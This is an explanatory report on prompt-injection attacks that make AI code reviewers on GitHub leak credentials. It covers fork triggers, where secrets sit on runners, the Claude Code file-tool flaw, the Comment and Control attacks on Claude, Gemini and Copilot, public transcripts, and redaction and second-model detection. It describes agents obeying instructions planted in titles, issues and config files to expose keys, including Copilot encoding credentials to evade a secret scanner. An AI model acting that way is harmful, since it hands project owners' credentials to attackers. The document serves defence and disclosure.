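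Attackers are improving as well, partly because they can use the same models. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections and tested it on a copy of the competition's scenarios. GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 successfully in 84 per cent of them, compared with 13 per cent for the human participants. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) also found that more capable models make better attackers. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was better than weaker models at rewording an attack to avoid suspicion.

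OpenAI's models still have trouble with instructions hidden in other material. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks, where the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, but on 3.77 per cent of indirect ones, where the instructions arrive through a tool. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) implies that the later GPT-6 Sol failed on about 2.9 per cent of indirect attacks. An attack on an AI reviewer doesn't quite match either category, because a workflow that pastes a description into the prompt gives the model the outsider's words together with the maintainers' instructions, at the same priority.

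A newer model isn't always safer, either. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in GitInject, followed both attacks in the configuration file. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant relationship between a model's score on difficult science questions and its resistance to attack. Resistance seemed to depend more on which company trained the model.

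A maintainer may also get answers from a model they didn't choose. Anthropic's software sends some requests that look related to hacking to the older Opus 4.8, and in the test with the stronger attacker it did this with about 64 per cent of Fable 5.1's requests. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is good evidence for the newer model, although the requests it answered may have been the less dangerous ones.

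A failed attack usually produces no warning. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, found that attacks compromised between 15 and 20 per cent of runs on average, depending on the measure of success. No model explicitly refused in more than 1 per cent of runs. A model that resists usually continues with its task, so the review may look normal even though someone has started testing the project's defences.

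Willison (2026) accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against using a model where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage. His example is a system that had withstood 6,000 attempts. By the formula above, the success rate could still be as high as about 0.06 per cent, and that limit applies only to attackers like those who had already tried. He points out that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

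Configuration files are the route with the least evidence about newer models. The newest models GitInject tested were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it tried only two configuration-file attacks on each. Anthropic breaks down Gray Swan's results by type of task, such as coding or computer use, not by where the instruction was placed. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 presumably resisted because of the content of the instructions, since they had no information about who wrote the file. If so, they would be less likely to reject an instruction that looks like an ordinary project rule.

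## How a secret comes within the reviewer's reach

Even a model that follows every planted instruction can disclose only what it can read. A project can store many credentials that its reviewer never gets near, because a secret passes through several stages before the model can copy it into a comment:

- Stored: GitHub keeps the value in the settings of an organisation, a repository or an environment, which is a named target such as "production".
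- Handed to a job: the workflow file names the secret, and GitHub supplies it for the event that started the job.
- Present on the runner: the value is in a file or in the memory of a running program.
- Readable: at least one of the model's tools can open that file or get at that program.

According to GitHub's *Secrets reference*, an organisation can store up to 1,000 secrets, and each repository and each environment up to 100, but a job receives only the ones its workflow names. Storing a secret therefore doesn't by itself expose it to the model. GitHub reads organisation and repository secrets when it queues a run, but reads environment secrets only when a job that uses the environment starts. A review job that doesn't use the "release" environment therefore never receives a publishing token stored there, even if the same workflow file also contains the release job.

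### Which events bring secrets with them

When a pull request comes from a fork, GitHub may withhold secrets even if the workflow names them, depending on who could have written the workflow file. The ordinary event, pull_request, runs that file as it would look after the merge, so the contributor may have changed it, perhaps by adding a step that prints every secret. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that such a job therefore gets a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN and no other secrets. This protects the project, but it also leaves an AI reviewer without the API key it needs to call its model.

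GitHub added a second event, pull_request_target, in August 2020 because the restrictions on forks had made routine tasks such as labelling pull requests or commenting on them very difficult (GitHub, 2020). The new event takes the workflow file from the project's default branch. Outside contributors can't edit that file, so GitHub considers it safe to supply the repository's secrets and a token that can make changes. The same announcement introduced workflow_run, which lets one workflow trigger another and, as GitHub notes, also comes with secrets.

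Maintainers choose the pull_request_target event when a job needs a credential to do something for an outsider's pull request, such as adding a label or running tests that download packages from a private registry. An AI reviewer needs one too. Isbarov and colleagues call the event the natural configuration for repositories that want outside contributions reviewed automatically. They switched Google's workflow to it for GitInject because a run triggered by a fork's pull request would otherwise have had no Gemini key to steal.

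They also point out that the pull_request trigger doesn't prevent theft of the GITHUB_TOKEN, since every job has one. For a pull request from a fork, though, the token is read-only, and in a public repository most of what it can read is already public.

The best-known misuse of pull_request_target, which security engineers call a "pwn request", doesn't involve a model. A maintainer wants to test a contributor's code with the secrets available, so the workflow fetches the code and runs it. Any command the contributor put in the build script then runs with the project's credentials, which has led to thefts. Fiedler and Larson (2026), in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, describe an attack on the Ultralytics project in December 2024 that began with a pull_request_target workflow and put malicious releases on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages.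 In March 2026, attackers compromised the security scanner Trivy three weeks after exploiting one of its pull_request_target workflows. The compromised scanner exposed an API token, and malicious versions of two more packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, followed.

GitHub's advice that a workflow should inspect a contributor's code only as data and never execute it isn't enough for an AI reviewer. Even if the reviewer only reads a change and runs none of it, a CLAUDE.md file in that change can still steer it. The agent already has the job's privileges, so the attacker only needs to write instructions that the agent will follow.

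In June 2026 GitHub released version 7 of actions/checkout, the standard step that copies a repository's code onto the runner. According to GitHub (2026), this version blocks workflows from fetching a fork's pull request code under pull_request_target, and the block was due to extend to older supported versions on 16 July. The change should also keep an outsider's CLAUDE.md or GEMINI.md off the runner in these workflows. Maintainers can opt out with a setting that has "unsafe" in its name, and the change doesn't protect workflows that pin an exact older version or fetch the code with another command.

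GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) later announced a broader restriction. From that date, public repositories would block the event altogether unless a policy explicitly allowed it. GitHub had first planned this for 2 November, and it scheduled two two-hour trial blocks so that maintainers could find the affected workflows. Private repositories keep the old behaviour. A public project that uses pull_request_target to give its reviewer a model key has to allow the event explicitly, which removes the default block's protection from that workflow.

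Neither change covers issues or comments. An outsider can open an issue or comment on one, and GitHub warns that an attacker could try to steal repository secrets through the jobs these events start. The planted bug report in Aikido's PromptPwnd test was an issue, so blocking pull_request_target would not have stopped it. Workflows that don't use a model are also at risk. Fiedler and Larson recount that in April 2026, a workflow in the elementary-data project pasted a comment's text into a script. One crafted comment ran as code with a token that could write to the repository, and the attacker used that token to get a malicious release published.

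When a fork triggers a workflow through pull_request, GitHub doesn't pass the runner any secrets except the GITHUB_TOKEN. This restriction doesn't apply to pull_request_target, or to workflows triggered by opening an issue, which doesn't require a fork. A maintainer could easily misjudge when secrets are exposed, because the note in GitHub's guide to using secrets describes the restriction as applying whenever a fork triggers the workflow.

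### Where secrets lie on a runner

Many workflows put the secret GitHub supplies in an environment variable. Each running program, or process, has its own set of these variables and normally passes a copy to every program it starts. A key given to the reviewer's software therefore also reaches the commands the model runs, unless something removes it first. Inputs to a ready-made action can also become environment variables, as the OpenAI key does in the Codex action.

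If a workflow inserts a secret directly into the text of a script, the runner saves the script to disk with the secret in it. On GitHub's own machines, those files disappear with the virtual machine. A project that operates its own runners has to make sure that one job can't access files left by an earlier job, and GitHub advises against reusing a self-hosted runner for workflows that start on pull_request_target.

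The checkout step, actions/checkout, also saves a copy of the GITHUB_TOKEN where Git, the version-control program, can read it, because later steps may need to fetch or upload code. Up to version 5, it saved the token in Git's configuration file inside the project folder, in an encoding that anyone can reverse. A maintainer could read the whole workflow file without seeing any mention of this copy.

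GPT-4o mini leaked this copy in GitInject after reading a pull request's description. Codex runs the model's commands in a sandbox, which restricts what they can access. But the sandbox allowed the model to read files, including Git's own, because a reviewer has to read the project.

GitHub's *Checkout v7* (2026) records that version 6 moved the token to a separate file in the runner's temporary folder. The token is harder to find there by accident, but it is still on the machine. GitInject's Claude workflow used version 6, and both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 published the token when a configuration file contained instructions to do so.

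A maintainer can stop the checkout step from saving the token by setting the persist-credentials option to false. Isbarov and colleagues tested this setting on nine attacks that all worked without it. Six still worked, including one that stole the Gemini API key, which the checkout step never handles. In a check for side effects, the reviewers completed all five harmless reviews. The researchers recommend the setting for every repository that uses the checkout step, with or without an AI agent.

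The reviewer's own software holds the key it uses to call the model's provider. An agent like Gemini CLI needs this key for as long as it runs, because every step of the review is another request to the provider. Google's software removes the key from the environment of the commands it starts but keeps it in its own environment. In GitInject, the planted instructions had the model run a command that read the key from the environment of the process above it.

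That workflow permitted five standard commands for displaying and searching text. On a runner, commands that can display source files can also display credential files. The list would not have alarmed many maintainers, because these are reasonable tools for a code reviewer.

Attackers who can run any program have more options. Trent (2026), in *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks*, describes how the Trivy malware searched the memory of running processes on other projects' runners for secrets that GitHub masks in logs, then searched the disk for cloud keys and login credentials. Researchers later estimated that the campaign exposed hundreds of thousands of credentials. No AI reviewer was involved, but the case is good evidence that attackers can recover secrets from these places in practice. GitHub clears from memory any secrets that a workflow doesn't reference,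 but it warns that a determined attacker can still harvest the GITHUB_TOKEN and any secrets the workflow does reference.

### Claude Code's file-reading tool

Anthropic had already changed its action in March 2026 to protect the model key from outsiders. In workflows that people without write access can start, Claude Code now removes Anthropic and cloud credentials from the environment of every program it launches. According to the release notes, this should prevent an attack in which a malicious issue gets Claude to run a command that reads the API key. The release notes also mention that the credentials stay in the main Claude process, which needs them for its own requests, and this limit turned out to matter.

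Microsoft ran its lab test with this protection on. Claude's Bash tool worked as Anthropic intended, running each shell command with the cleaned environment inside a sandbox created by the Linux program Bubblewrap.

The Read tool, which opens files, didn't go through the sandbox. It doesn't start a separate program, so the main Claude process opened each file itself, with its credentials still in place. Linux exposes a process's environment variables as a file. When Claude followed the planted text and used the Read tool on that file, the tool returned the main process's variables, including the Anthropic API key.

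Microsoft's researchers needed the source code to find this. They first got a working shell on the lab runner and had a frontier model explore from there, but an hour of automated analysis produced nothing useful. They then gave the model the code of Anthropic's action and an obfuscated copy of the software development kit it uses, and directed the analysis themselves. An attacker could have done the same, since the action is open source.

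Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128. The Read tool now refuses to open some sensitive system files, whatever prompted the request. Workflows that run older versions don't have this protection.

Microsoft's account describes one successful attack in a lab and does not report a success rate or a theft from a real project. The demonstration is still strong evidence that the reviewer could reach the secret. The wording of an attack can affect whether a model complies, but it did not affect the Read tool's access to that file. Any model that made the same request in the same setup would have received the key.

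The fix blocked this route but left the key in place. Claude Code still has to authenticate its requests, so a future tool that opens files from inside the main process would need the same restriction. Gemini CLI had a similar weakness, but there a command could look into the process that had started it, while Claude Code's file tool was part of the main process. Both companies had hidden the key from the commands the model ran, but the model had another way to read it. Hiding a secret from one tool still leaves it in the job. If the key were kept outside the reviewer's environment, no tool on the runner could return it.

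### Why simulators misjudge reach

These details are easy to miss without a real runner. In GitInject's comparison, AgentDojo missed 71 per cent of the attacks that worked live, often because its simulated machine differed from a real one. AgentDojo replaces the shell with a simulated one. When a model followed the planted instruction and looked for the checkout credential, the simulated shell returned nothing, so AgentDojo counted the attack as a failure. The same command on GitHub returned a working token.

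Some attacks worked in the AgentDojo simulator only because it had no equivalent of the real sandbox, which removes the token from the environment, or of the network rules that block connections to outside servers.

Both mistakes can concern the same secret, as with the GITHUB_TOKEN. A command that searched the environment for it found nothing, but the checkout step had left a working copy in a file that another command opened. Isbarov and colleagues had first tried three simpler attacks, and the sandbox and network restrictions stopped all of them. Someone who had tested only those three might have concluded that the token was safe.

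Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a simulator detects such problems. AgentDojo matched the live results in 73.9 per cent of cases. The other two simulators matched them in 79.7 per cent, but only because they predicted that every attack would fail, and 55 of the 69 did.

AgentDojo's 71 per cent isn't a reliable measure of its general error rate, because the 69 cases came from only ten tasks, and the researchers designed six of those around things that exist only on a live runner, such as the saved checkout credential. The developers hadn't built the simulators for this purpose. With only 14 working attacks, the 95 per cent confidence interval is also wide, from 45 to 88 per cent. Even that is probably too narrow, because the cases reuse the same tasks with different models and so aren't fully independent. Isbarov and colleagues expect a simulator with a realistic copy of the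 runner's files and variables to do better.

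## Which outputs are public, and what a full transcript adds

Outsiders can't see a secret that a tool returns to the model unless some part of the job writes it somewhere public. A review job on a public repository can do that in several places.

| Output | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on a pull request or issue | Anyone, and GitHub emails it to people following the thread | Until somebody deletes it, though the emails remain |
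| Edited issue | Anyone | Until the next edit, with earlier versions in the edit history |
| Run log | Anyone with a GitHub account | 90 days by default |
| Run summary, a formatted report on the run's page | Anyone who can open that page | As long as the page exists |
| Uploaded file, which GitHub calls an artifact | Anyone with a GitHub account | 90 days by default |
| Commit | Anyone | Indefinitely, including in other people's copies |
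| Full transcript | Anyone who can read the log, summary or file that contains it | As long as that output |

In a private repository, only people with access can read any of these.

When someone edits a comment, GitHub keeps the earlier versions, and readers can open them until somebody deletes them. When a user mentions Claude in a pull request, Anthropic's action replies with a comment and updates it as the work proceeds. If an early version of that comment contained a key, the key could still be in the edit history after the final version replaced it.

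Maintainers may not know which of these outputs their reviewer uses, because that depends on the settings and sometimes on the version. Anthropic's quick setup generates a review workflow that now posts its findings on the pull request. Before version 2.1.229 of Claude Code, the generated workflow wrote them only to the run log, and projects that haven't updated their workflow file may still use the old version. Few people read the log of a successful job, so a secret there could go unnoticed for weeks.

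### Writing a secret and reading one

A review comment normally contains only what the model wrote, but a full transcript also contains what the tools returned. If a job publishes the transcript, the model can leak a secret just by reading the secret with a tool.

Suppose an outsider opens an issue about a crash and asks for the program's current settings in what looks like a troubleshooting checklist. The model opens a settings file that contains the project's API key. It replies with the harmless settings and a note that it has left out a credential.

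If the job publishes only that reply, the attack fails. The outsider learns that a key exists but not what it is, and the maintainers get a warning.

If the job also prints the full transcript in a public log, the log contains the model's request to open the file, the whole file with the key in it, and the model's refusal to reveal the key. Unless GitHub's masking of known secrets catches the key, the outsider can read it in the log despite the refusal. The outsider can also infer from the refusal that there is something to look for.

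The same comparison works with probabilities. Let r be the chance that a tool returns the secret during the run, and w the chance that the model then writes it in its reply. Ignoring any masking:

P(the reply contains the secret) = r × w

P(the full transcript contains the secret) = r

If r is 20 per cent and w is 5 per cent (both invented values), a reply leaks the secret in 1 per cent of attempts and a transcript leaks it in 20 per cent. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one leak is about 18 per cent through replies and 99 per cent through transcripts. Publishing the transcript multiplies the risk per attempt by 1/w, so it raises it most for models that are good at withholding secrets. Training a model not to repeat credentials lowers w, but it doesn't reduce leaks from a project that publishes everything the model read.

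In Microsoft's lab test, Claude printed only an altered version of the key, but the Read tool had already returned the original. If the job had published a full transcript, the attacker wouldn't have needed Claude to print anything, although GitHub's masking might have hidden the original.

A transcript can also leak a secret without any attacker. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a case found in a check of local agent logs. An agent had run an ordinary debugging command that listed the programs running on the machine. One program's command line included an Azure OpenAI key as a fallback value, so the key ended up in the tool result and then in the transcript, though nobody had typed it into a prompt or asked for it. That transcript went to a model provider, not to the public, but the same command in a job with a public transcript would have published the key.

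Programs that print too much cause the same problem. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, and found 1,708 security issues in 520 of them. Leftover debugging statements accounted for 73.5 per cent of the vulnerability patterns. These statements used to show credentials on a developer's screen, but agent software gives the model whatever a program prints.

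### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions expose

Anthropic's action has an option called show_full_output, which is off by default. According to *Security*, a guide in the action's official repository, turning it on prints all of Claude Code's messages to the run log, which anyone can see if the repository is public. These messages include complete tool results, file contents and responses from other services that may contain tokens. With the option off, the log has only essential information such as errors and whether the run finished.

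The option also turns on automatically when a maintainer enables GitHub's debug mode for steps by setting a secret called ACTIONS_STEP_DEBUG to true. A maintainer who does this to investigate failing tests could easily publish the reviewer's full transcript by accident, without changing any of the reviewer's own settings. Turning debug mode off affects only later runs, so existing logs stay up until they expire or somebody deletes them.

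Anthropic advises using full output only in private repositories with controlled access, when debugging outside production, or after checking that the output will contain no secrets. It is hard to be sure the output will contain no secrets when the job reads text from outsiders, because they may influence which files the model opens.

A transcript can also appear outside the log. Anthropic's action saves a record of each run, the execution file, on the runner. A copy of the action's code in Ecosyste.ms, a public catalogue of software packages, includes a step that writes the whole execution file into the run summary under the heading "Claude Code Report". Anthropic turned that report off by default in version 1.0.65, but a workflow can turn it back on or upload the file as an artifact.

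A public transcript would still carry some risk even if a maintainer allowed it only for pull requests from a trusted bot such as Dependabot, which proposes updates to the packages a project depends on. Dependabot's descriptions often quote release notes that the packages' developers wrote, and some of that text may be untrustworthy.

OpenAI's action outputs much less. In the October 2025 version of its repository, the only listed output is the model's final message, and the optional output file contains that message. A project can post the message or upload the file without publishing any tool results. If the model has written a secret into its final message, both will contain it, as in the GitInject run where Isbarov and colleagues recovered a GITHUB_TOKEN from the reviewer's comment.

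That list covers only what the action passes to later steps. The run log is separate, and a maintainer can see what Codex prints there while it works by opening the log of a real run.

A newer OpenAI sample also separates the job that runs the model from the job that posts the comment less strictly. The 2025 sample gave the model's job permission only to read the repository, while the newer one also lets that job's token write to pull requests. Codex's default sandbox has no network access, so the model shouldn't be able to use the token to post something itself, but the 2025 sample didn't depend on the sandbox to prevent this.

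### Why projects publish transcripts

A transcript is the best way to find out what a reviewer did. If a review reports no problems, the comment alone doesn't show whether the model read the right files or ran out of attempts before opening any. A maintainer needs the tool calls to work out why a job failed, and a contributor who disagrees with a verdict may want to see what it was based on. Open-source projects also tend to review code in public, and the test logs that people are used to reading have always been open.

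Keeping a record takes very little storage. *Soei* (2026), which proposes a system for recording coding agents' work, condensed five months of one developer's agent activity into a file of about 15 megabytes. But a project can keep a record for its maintainers without making it public, and the same study gives a good reason to be careful about sharing it.

The developer's raw logs contained strings that looked like credentials in 16 of 45 sessions. Most were only pattern matches, but 208 records had high-confidence matches to real kinds of token. These came from five different tokens, which appeared repeatedly across 11 sessions. The condensed record had no matches, because the system filtered the text before saving it.

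Of the 1,326 matching records, 654 were the agent's own messages, 628 were text it passed to tools, and only 44 were the developer's prompts. None were tool results, so removing tool results from a transcript before publishing it would not be enough to keep secrets out. An agent can repeat a secret in a message or command partway through its work and leave it out of the final answer.

These were one developer's private logs. Nobody seems to have counted the credentials in transcripts that review jobs have published. The nearest public evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched its posts and comments and found 572 matches for API key patterns, from 101 agents. At least one string had the format of an Anthropic key. The researchers didn't test whether the keys worked, so some may be examples or made up. The agents also wrote these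 posts themselves, so the posts are more like review comments than transcripts.

### Comment and Control

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026), published in April 2026, describes three attacks in which an AI agent on GitHub leaked credentials through GitHub itself. Aonan Guan, a security engineer, did part of the work with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. "Comment and control" is a pun on "command and control", the term for the servers that attackers use to direct machines they have taken over. These attacks needed no such server, because the outsider sent instructions and received the secrets through GitHub, with a different return channel in each attack.

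The first target was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic action that checks pull requests for security flaws and is separate from the general action Microsoft tested. The action put the pull request's title directly into the prompt, and Guan wrote a title containing instructions. Claude ran commands that exposed the job's credentials, then reported the results as a security finding. The action posted the finding as a comment, which included an Anthropic API key and a GITHUB_TOKEN. The same values appeared in the run log. Guan considers the log the stealthier channel because an attacker can read it without leaving anything in the pull request's conversation.

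The second target was Google's action for Gemini CLI. Guan's team opened an issue with instructions in its title and added more in comments, and the agent posted the full Gemini API key on the public issue. A few months earlier, Aikido had obtained a key from a Gemini workflow by getting the model to edit the issue's body. Together, the attacks show that blocking a model from editing issues isn't much use if it can still reply to them.

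The third target, GitHub's Copilot coding agent, had more protection. Its software removed sensitive variables from the commands the agent ran, scanned changes for secrets before uploading them, and blocked connections to unapproved servers. Guan hid instructions in an HTML comment inside an issue that otherwise looked like a harmless request. Someone with access to the project had to assign the issue to Copilot, but that person would have seen only the visible text.

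Copilot ran a command that collected information about the machine's running programs, saved it in an encoded file, and included the file in a pull request. All three protections failed. The filter had removed credentials only from the command's own environment, so they were still available from other programs. The scanner looked for the usual beginnings of GitHub tokens and didn't recognise the encoded ones. The network rules had to allow connections to GitHub so that the agent could upload commits. Guan downloaded the file, decoded it and found four credentials.

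In this case, the command sent its result straight to a file, so the model could publish the credentials without repeating them in a message, and perhaps without receiving them as input. Training a model to refuse to write out keys might not stop it from committing one this way. A project whose agent can create commits therefore has to check the committed files as well as the messages.

The companies accepted the reports but responded differently:

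- Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, and paid Guan $100. It said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", blocked the command that the attack had used, and added security advice to the documentation.
- Google paid $1,337. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan later explained that Google had added warnings to the model's instructions and left its tools unchanged.
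- GitHub first closed the report, calling the problem a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's own code that GitHub had meant to prevent this. GitHub then reopened the report, described the problem as an architectural limitation and paid $500.

None of these responses closed the channel through which the secret leaked. Anthropic's change made the credentials a little harder to reach, and Google's was meant to make the model less likely to comply. Guan thinks both leave the underlying problem in place. Other commands can retrieve the same information as the one Anthropic blocked, although Guan didn't attempt a complete attack after the fix. The companies couldn't easily have closed the channels, because a reviewer that can't comment or a coding agent that can't commit would be of little use.

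The three demonstrations are strong evidence that ordinary outputs can leak secrets from different companies' products, but weaker evidence of how many projects are at risk. Guan doesn't report how often the attacks worked, and GitHub's default restrictions on forks would stop an outsider from using the first attack on many repositories. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, identified 4,174 GitHub workflows that outsiders could hijack, for example to leak credentials, and recommends limiting the outputs an attacker can see.

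### Why deleting a leaked secret isn't enough

Deleting a comment that contains a key stops new readers from finding it there, but the key still works for anyone who already has a copy. The emails have gone out, and someone may have saved the log. A key in a commit is worse, since every fork or downloaded copy of the repository may include it. The study of agent skills found that leaked credentials persisted in forks after the original developers removed them.

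The owner has to revoke the credential, which means telling the service that issued it to stop accepting it. For an Anthropic API key, the owner does this by deleting the key in the company's console.

Many owners revoke leaked credentials late or never. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites earlier research by Meli and colleagues, who found that many secrets on GitHub still worked long after the commit that exposed them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a more recent survey, which counted 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub in 2025. Of these, 24,008 were in configuration files for MCP, a protocol that connects models to tools, and 2,117 of those (about 9 per cent) were valid. The other 91 per cent may include placeholders and expired test keys as well as revoked credentials, so the figure doesn't measure how diligent owners are.

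How long strangers take to find an exposed key also matters less here than it does for accidental leaks, where they have to search GitHub for it. An outsider who attacks a reviewer opened the issue or pull request themselves, so they already know which page the answer will appear on, and a simple script can check that page every few seconds. A maintainer who notices the comment after five minutes should assume that the attacker has the key.

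Revoking credentials before cleaning up is therefore safer, and it keeps the evidence available while the maintainers work out what else leaked. The file that Copilot committed held four credentials, and revoking only the most obvious one would have left the others usable. With a full transcript, the maintainers likewise have to check everything the tools returned, including results unrelated to the attack.

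A GITHUB_TOKEN is easier to deal with because it expires when the job ends, so cancelling a running job should make it expire sooner. A personal access token stays the same across runs, and Anthropic's security guide warns that an attacker could use prompt injection to recover part or all of it over time. The guide therefore tells maintainers not to use one in workflows that people without write access can start. A few characters in each of several comments might not look like a leak, and the attacker would still have any characters collected before the comments were deleted.

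## What redaction can and cannot catch

If a filter removes a secret before the job publishes it, the maintainers don't have to rush to revoke the credential. Filters mainly work by comparing the output with the secrets the job holds, searching it for strings formatted like credentials, or passing it to a second model for inspection.

### Masking known values

The simplest filter has a list of the job's secrets and replaces each one with asterisks wherever it appears. On GitHub, the runner does this to the text that steps print, before it reaches the log. According to the guide for GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that organisations host themselves, the runner looks for exact matches and for common encodings of each value, such as Base64, which rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

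GitHub documents two limits on masking. It doesn't guarantee that masking will catch every transformed version of a secret, because there are many ways to transform one. The runner also masks only the secrets used in the current job. Suppose a review job saves a transcript that contains the model key, and a later job that doesn't use the key prints the transcript. The later job's runner has no copy of the key to compare with the text, so the key appears in the log.

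Masking can also fail within a single job. Some maintainers store several credentials together as one structured secret, and the runner then looks for the whole block. SonarSource, which makes code-checking tools, warns that the runner won't recognise a single password that a step extracts from the block. A temporary cloud credential that the job obtains while running isn't a stored secret, so the workflow has to register it for masking, as GitHub advises for any sensitive value of this kind. Even printing can change a value. CloudBees' *Mask ephemeral secrets in Pipeline build logs*, a guide to a different build system, points out that a shell may add escape characters when it prints a password containing symbols, and the match then fails.

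GitHub describes this masking only for logs. A comment reaches GitHub through a separate request, and an uploaded file contains whatever the job wrote to it. A project that wants to mask known values in comments or uploaded files has to add its own filter.

False alarms are common with short secrets but rare with long random keys, because the same 40 characters almost never appear by chance. In the forum thread *Why is "fortran" censored in the log display?*, a developer asked why asterisks had replaced the name of a programming language, apparently because it matched a Docker Hub username the developer had recently stored as a secret. Masking a word like that protects very little, since readers can often guess it from the rest of the line.

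### Matching known formats

Many companies issue keys with a fixed prefix, length and set of characters. A scanner can use a regular expression, a rule for matching text, to flag every string in that format. The scanner needs the format in advance but not the key itself, so it can find credentials that nobody registered with it, such as one a developer left in a test file.

The runner also applies this method to logs. GitHub's list of automatically masked types includes GitHub's own tokens, npm publishing tokens, database connection strings and several kinds of Azure key. It has no entry for API keys from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which an AI reviewer is most likely to use. The runner normally masks one of these keys only if the job received it as a secret.

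Pattern scanning covers more outputs than the runner's masking does. Microsoft says GitHub redacts known credential patterns in pull requests and issues as well as logs, and GitHub runs secret scanning on code that its Copilot agent writes. In repositories, though, scanning often flags a credential that is already in a commit, too late to prevent the leak.

The main drawback of redaction is false alarms, because documentation and tests are full of sample keys. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) scanned 230,935 sessions from an AI agent for security work and found credential patterns in the prompts of 1,174. Removing matches that looked like placeholders left 1,059 sessions, or 0.46 per cent of the total, so about one in ten of the flagged sessions had contained only placeholders.

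Passwords are harder to catch because people choose them and they have no fixed format. A rule broad enough to match most passwords would also match much ordinary code. GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* explains that the company turned to language models for this reason.

### Having a second model inspect the output

A model can use the surrounding text to judge whether a string is a real credential. It doesn't need to know the secret's value or exact format beforehand, but it must be trained or told what counts as a secret. Before publication, it can inspect any output the job passes to it, including comments, files and whole transcripts.

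GitHub's first version used GPT-3.5-Turbo and worked reasonably well in the company's own tests, but it failed badly in some customers' repositories, where it had trouble with unusual file types. GitHub improved the instructions, added more varied tests and tried using a larger model to confirm what the smaller one found. False alarms fell by as much as 94 per cent in some organisations, with very few extra missed passwords. The larger model used more computing power, and GitHub saved some by skipping file types it expected to contain no credentials.

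Models are also good at picking out the real secrets among strings that a pattern scanner flags. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on 3,000 flagged strings, half of them real secrets, so a pattern scanner alone would be right half the time. A small Llama model, further trained for the task, had an F1 score of 0.985. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are real secrets, with recall, the share of real secrets that are flagged. Because every string in the test had already matched a pattern, the score doesn't measure how well the model finds secrets that pattern scanners miss.

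*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures. The filter is a small model that labels each token of a text as ordinary or as one of eight kinds of sensitive information. It can run on a laptop, so a project could use it without sending the output to another company. On a public collection of code that contains credentials, its per-token recall was 96.5 per cent and its precision 75 per cent.

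A quarter of the tokens it flagged in that test weren't part of a real secret. Review comments could cause similar false positives because they often quote hashes (strings that identify a version of a file or commit). De Bourcy and colleagues say their filter may wrongly remove things such as hashes and sample credentials.

False alarms matter more when real leaks are rare. In a hypothetical example, one comment in 10,000 contains a key, and a filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless comments. The filter will raise about 100 false alarms for every key it finds. If each alarm blocks a review, maintainers may turn the filter off.

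The filter's recall depends a good deal on context. In a separate test on short examples, it found 70.8 per cent of secrets when the text before the value explained what it was, 41.6 per cent when the explanation came after, and 36.1 per cent when there was no explanation. The examples were synthetic, but an attacker who controls the wording of a comment can leave out the explanation.

De Bourcy and colleagues also tried to confuse the filter with credentials and other sensitive information. Recall was 68.7 per cent when the text described a value as something harmless, and 63.1 per cent when it had unusual spacing. They describe the filter as one layer of protection and warn against treating it as a guarantee.

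### The output checks in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the system for writing AI jobs in ordinary prose, combines these methods and adds a delay before anything becomes public. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes an agent with read-only access to the repository. When the agent tries to post a comment or propose a change, the system saves the request in a file for later jobs to check.

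After the agent finishes, a redaction step collects the names of the secrets mentioned in the workflow. It searches the agent's text files, logs and structured data for the secrets' exact values, and replaces each one with its first three characters and a row of asterisks. This step runs even if an earlier step failed, because a failed run can also leave secrets in its logs. Maintainers can add steps to mask other values.

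The job then uploads the cleaned files, and a separate detection job downloads them. A second model reads the proposed output, any code changes and the original prompt. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, this model checks for leaked secrets in the output, malicious code changes and signs of prompt injection. If it finds any of these, the workflow fails and posts nothing. The workflow also posts nothing if the detection job itself breaks down.

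Other jobs, which have permission to write, post the results only after the detection job passes. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) adds that maintainers can limit the kinds and number of changes an agent may request, for example to no more than three pull requests per run. The system can also remove web addresses from the text. All of these checks apply to the final output, so they could stop a secret in a reviewer's comment even after the reviewer has complied with an attack.

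This arrangement is much stronger than a job that posts the model's message unchecked. Its exact-match step still misses an altered value, so catching one depends on the detection model. That model has only the saved files and no access to the original agent's environment, so it has to recognise a disguised key without the real key to compare it with. By default it uses the same AI engine as the reviewer, and it reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so wording that misled the reviewer might mislead the detector too. The detector's separate instructions and lack of write access limit the damage, but GitHub's documentation doesn't give a detection rate.

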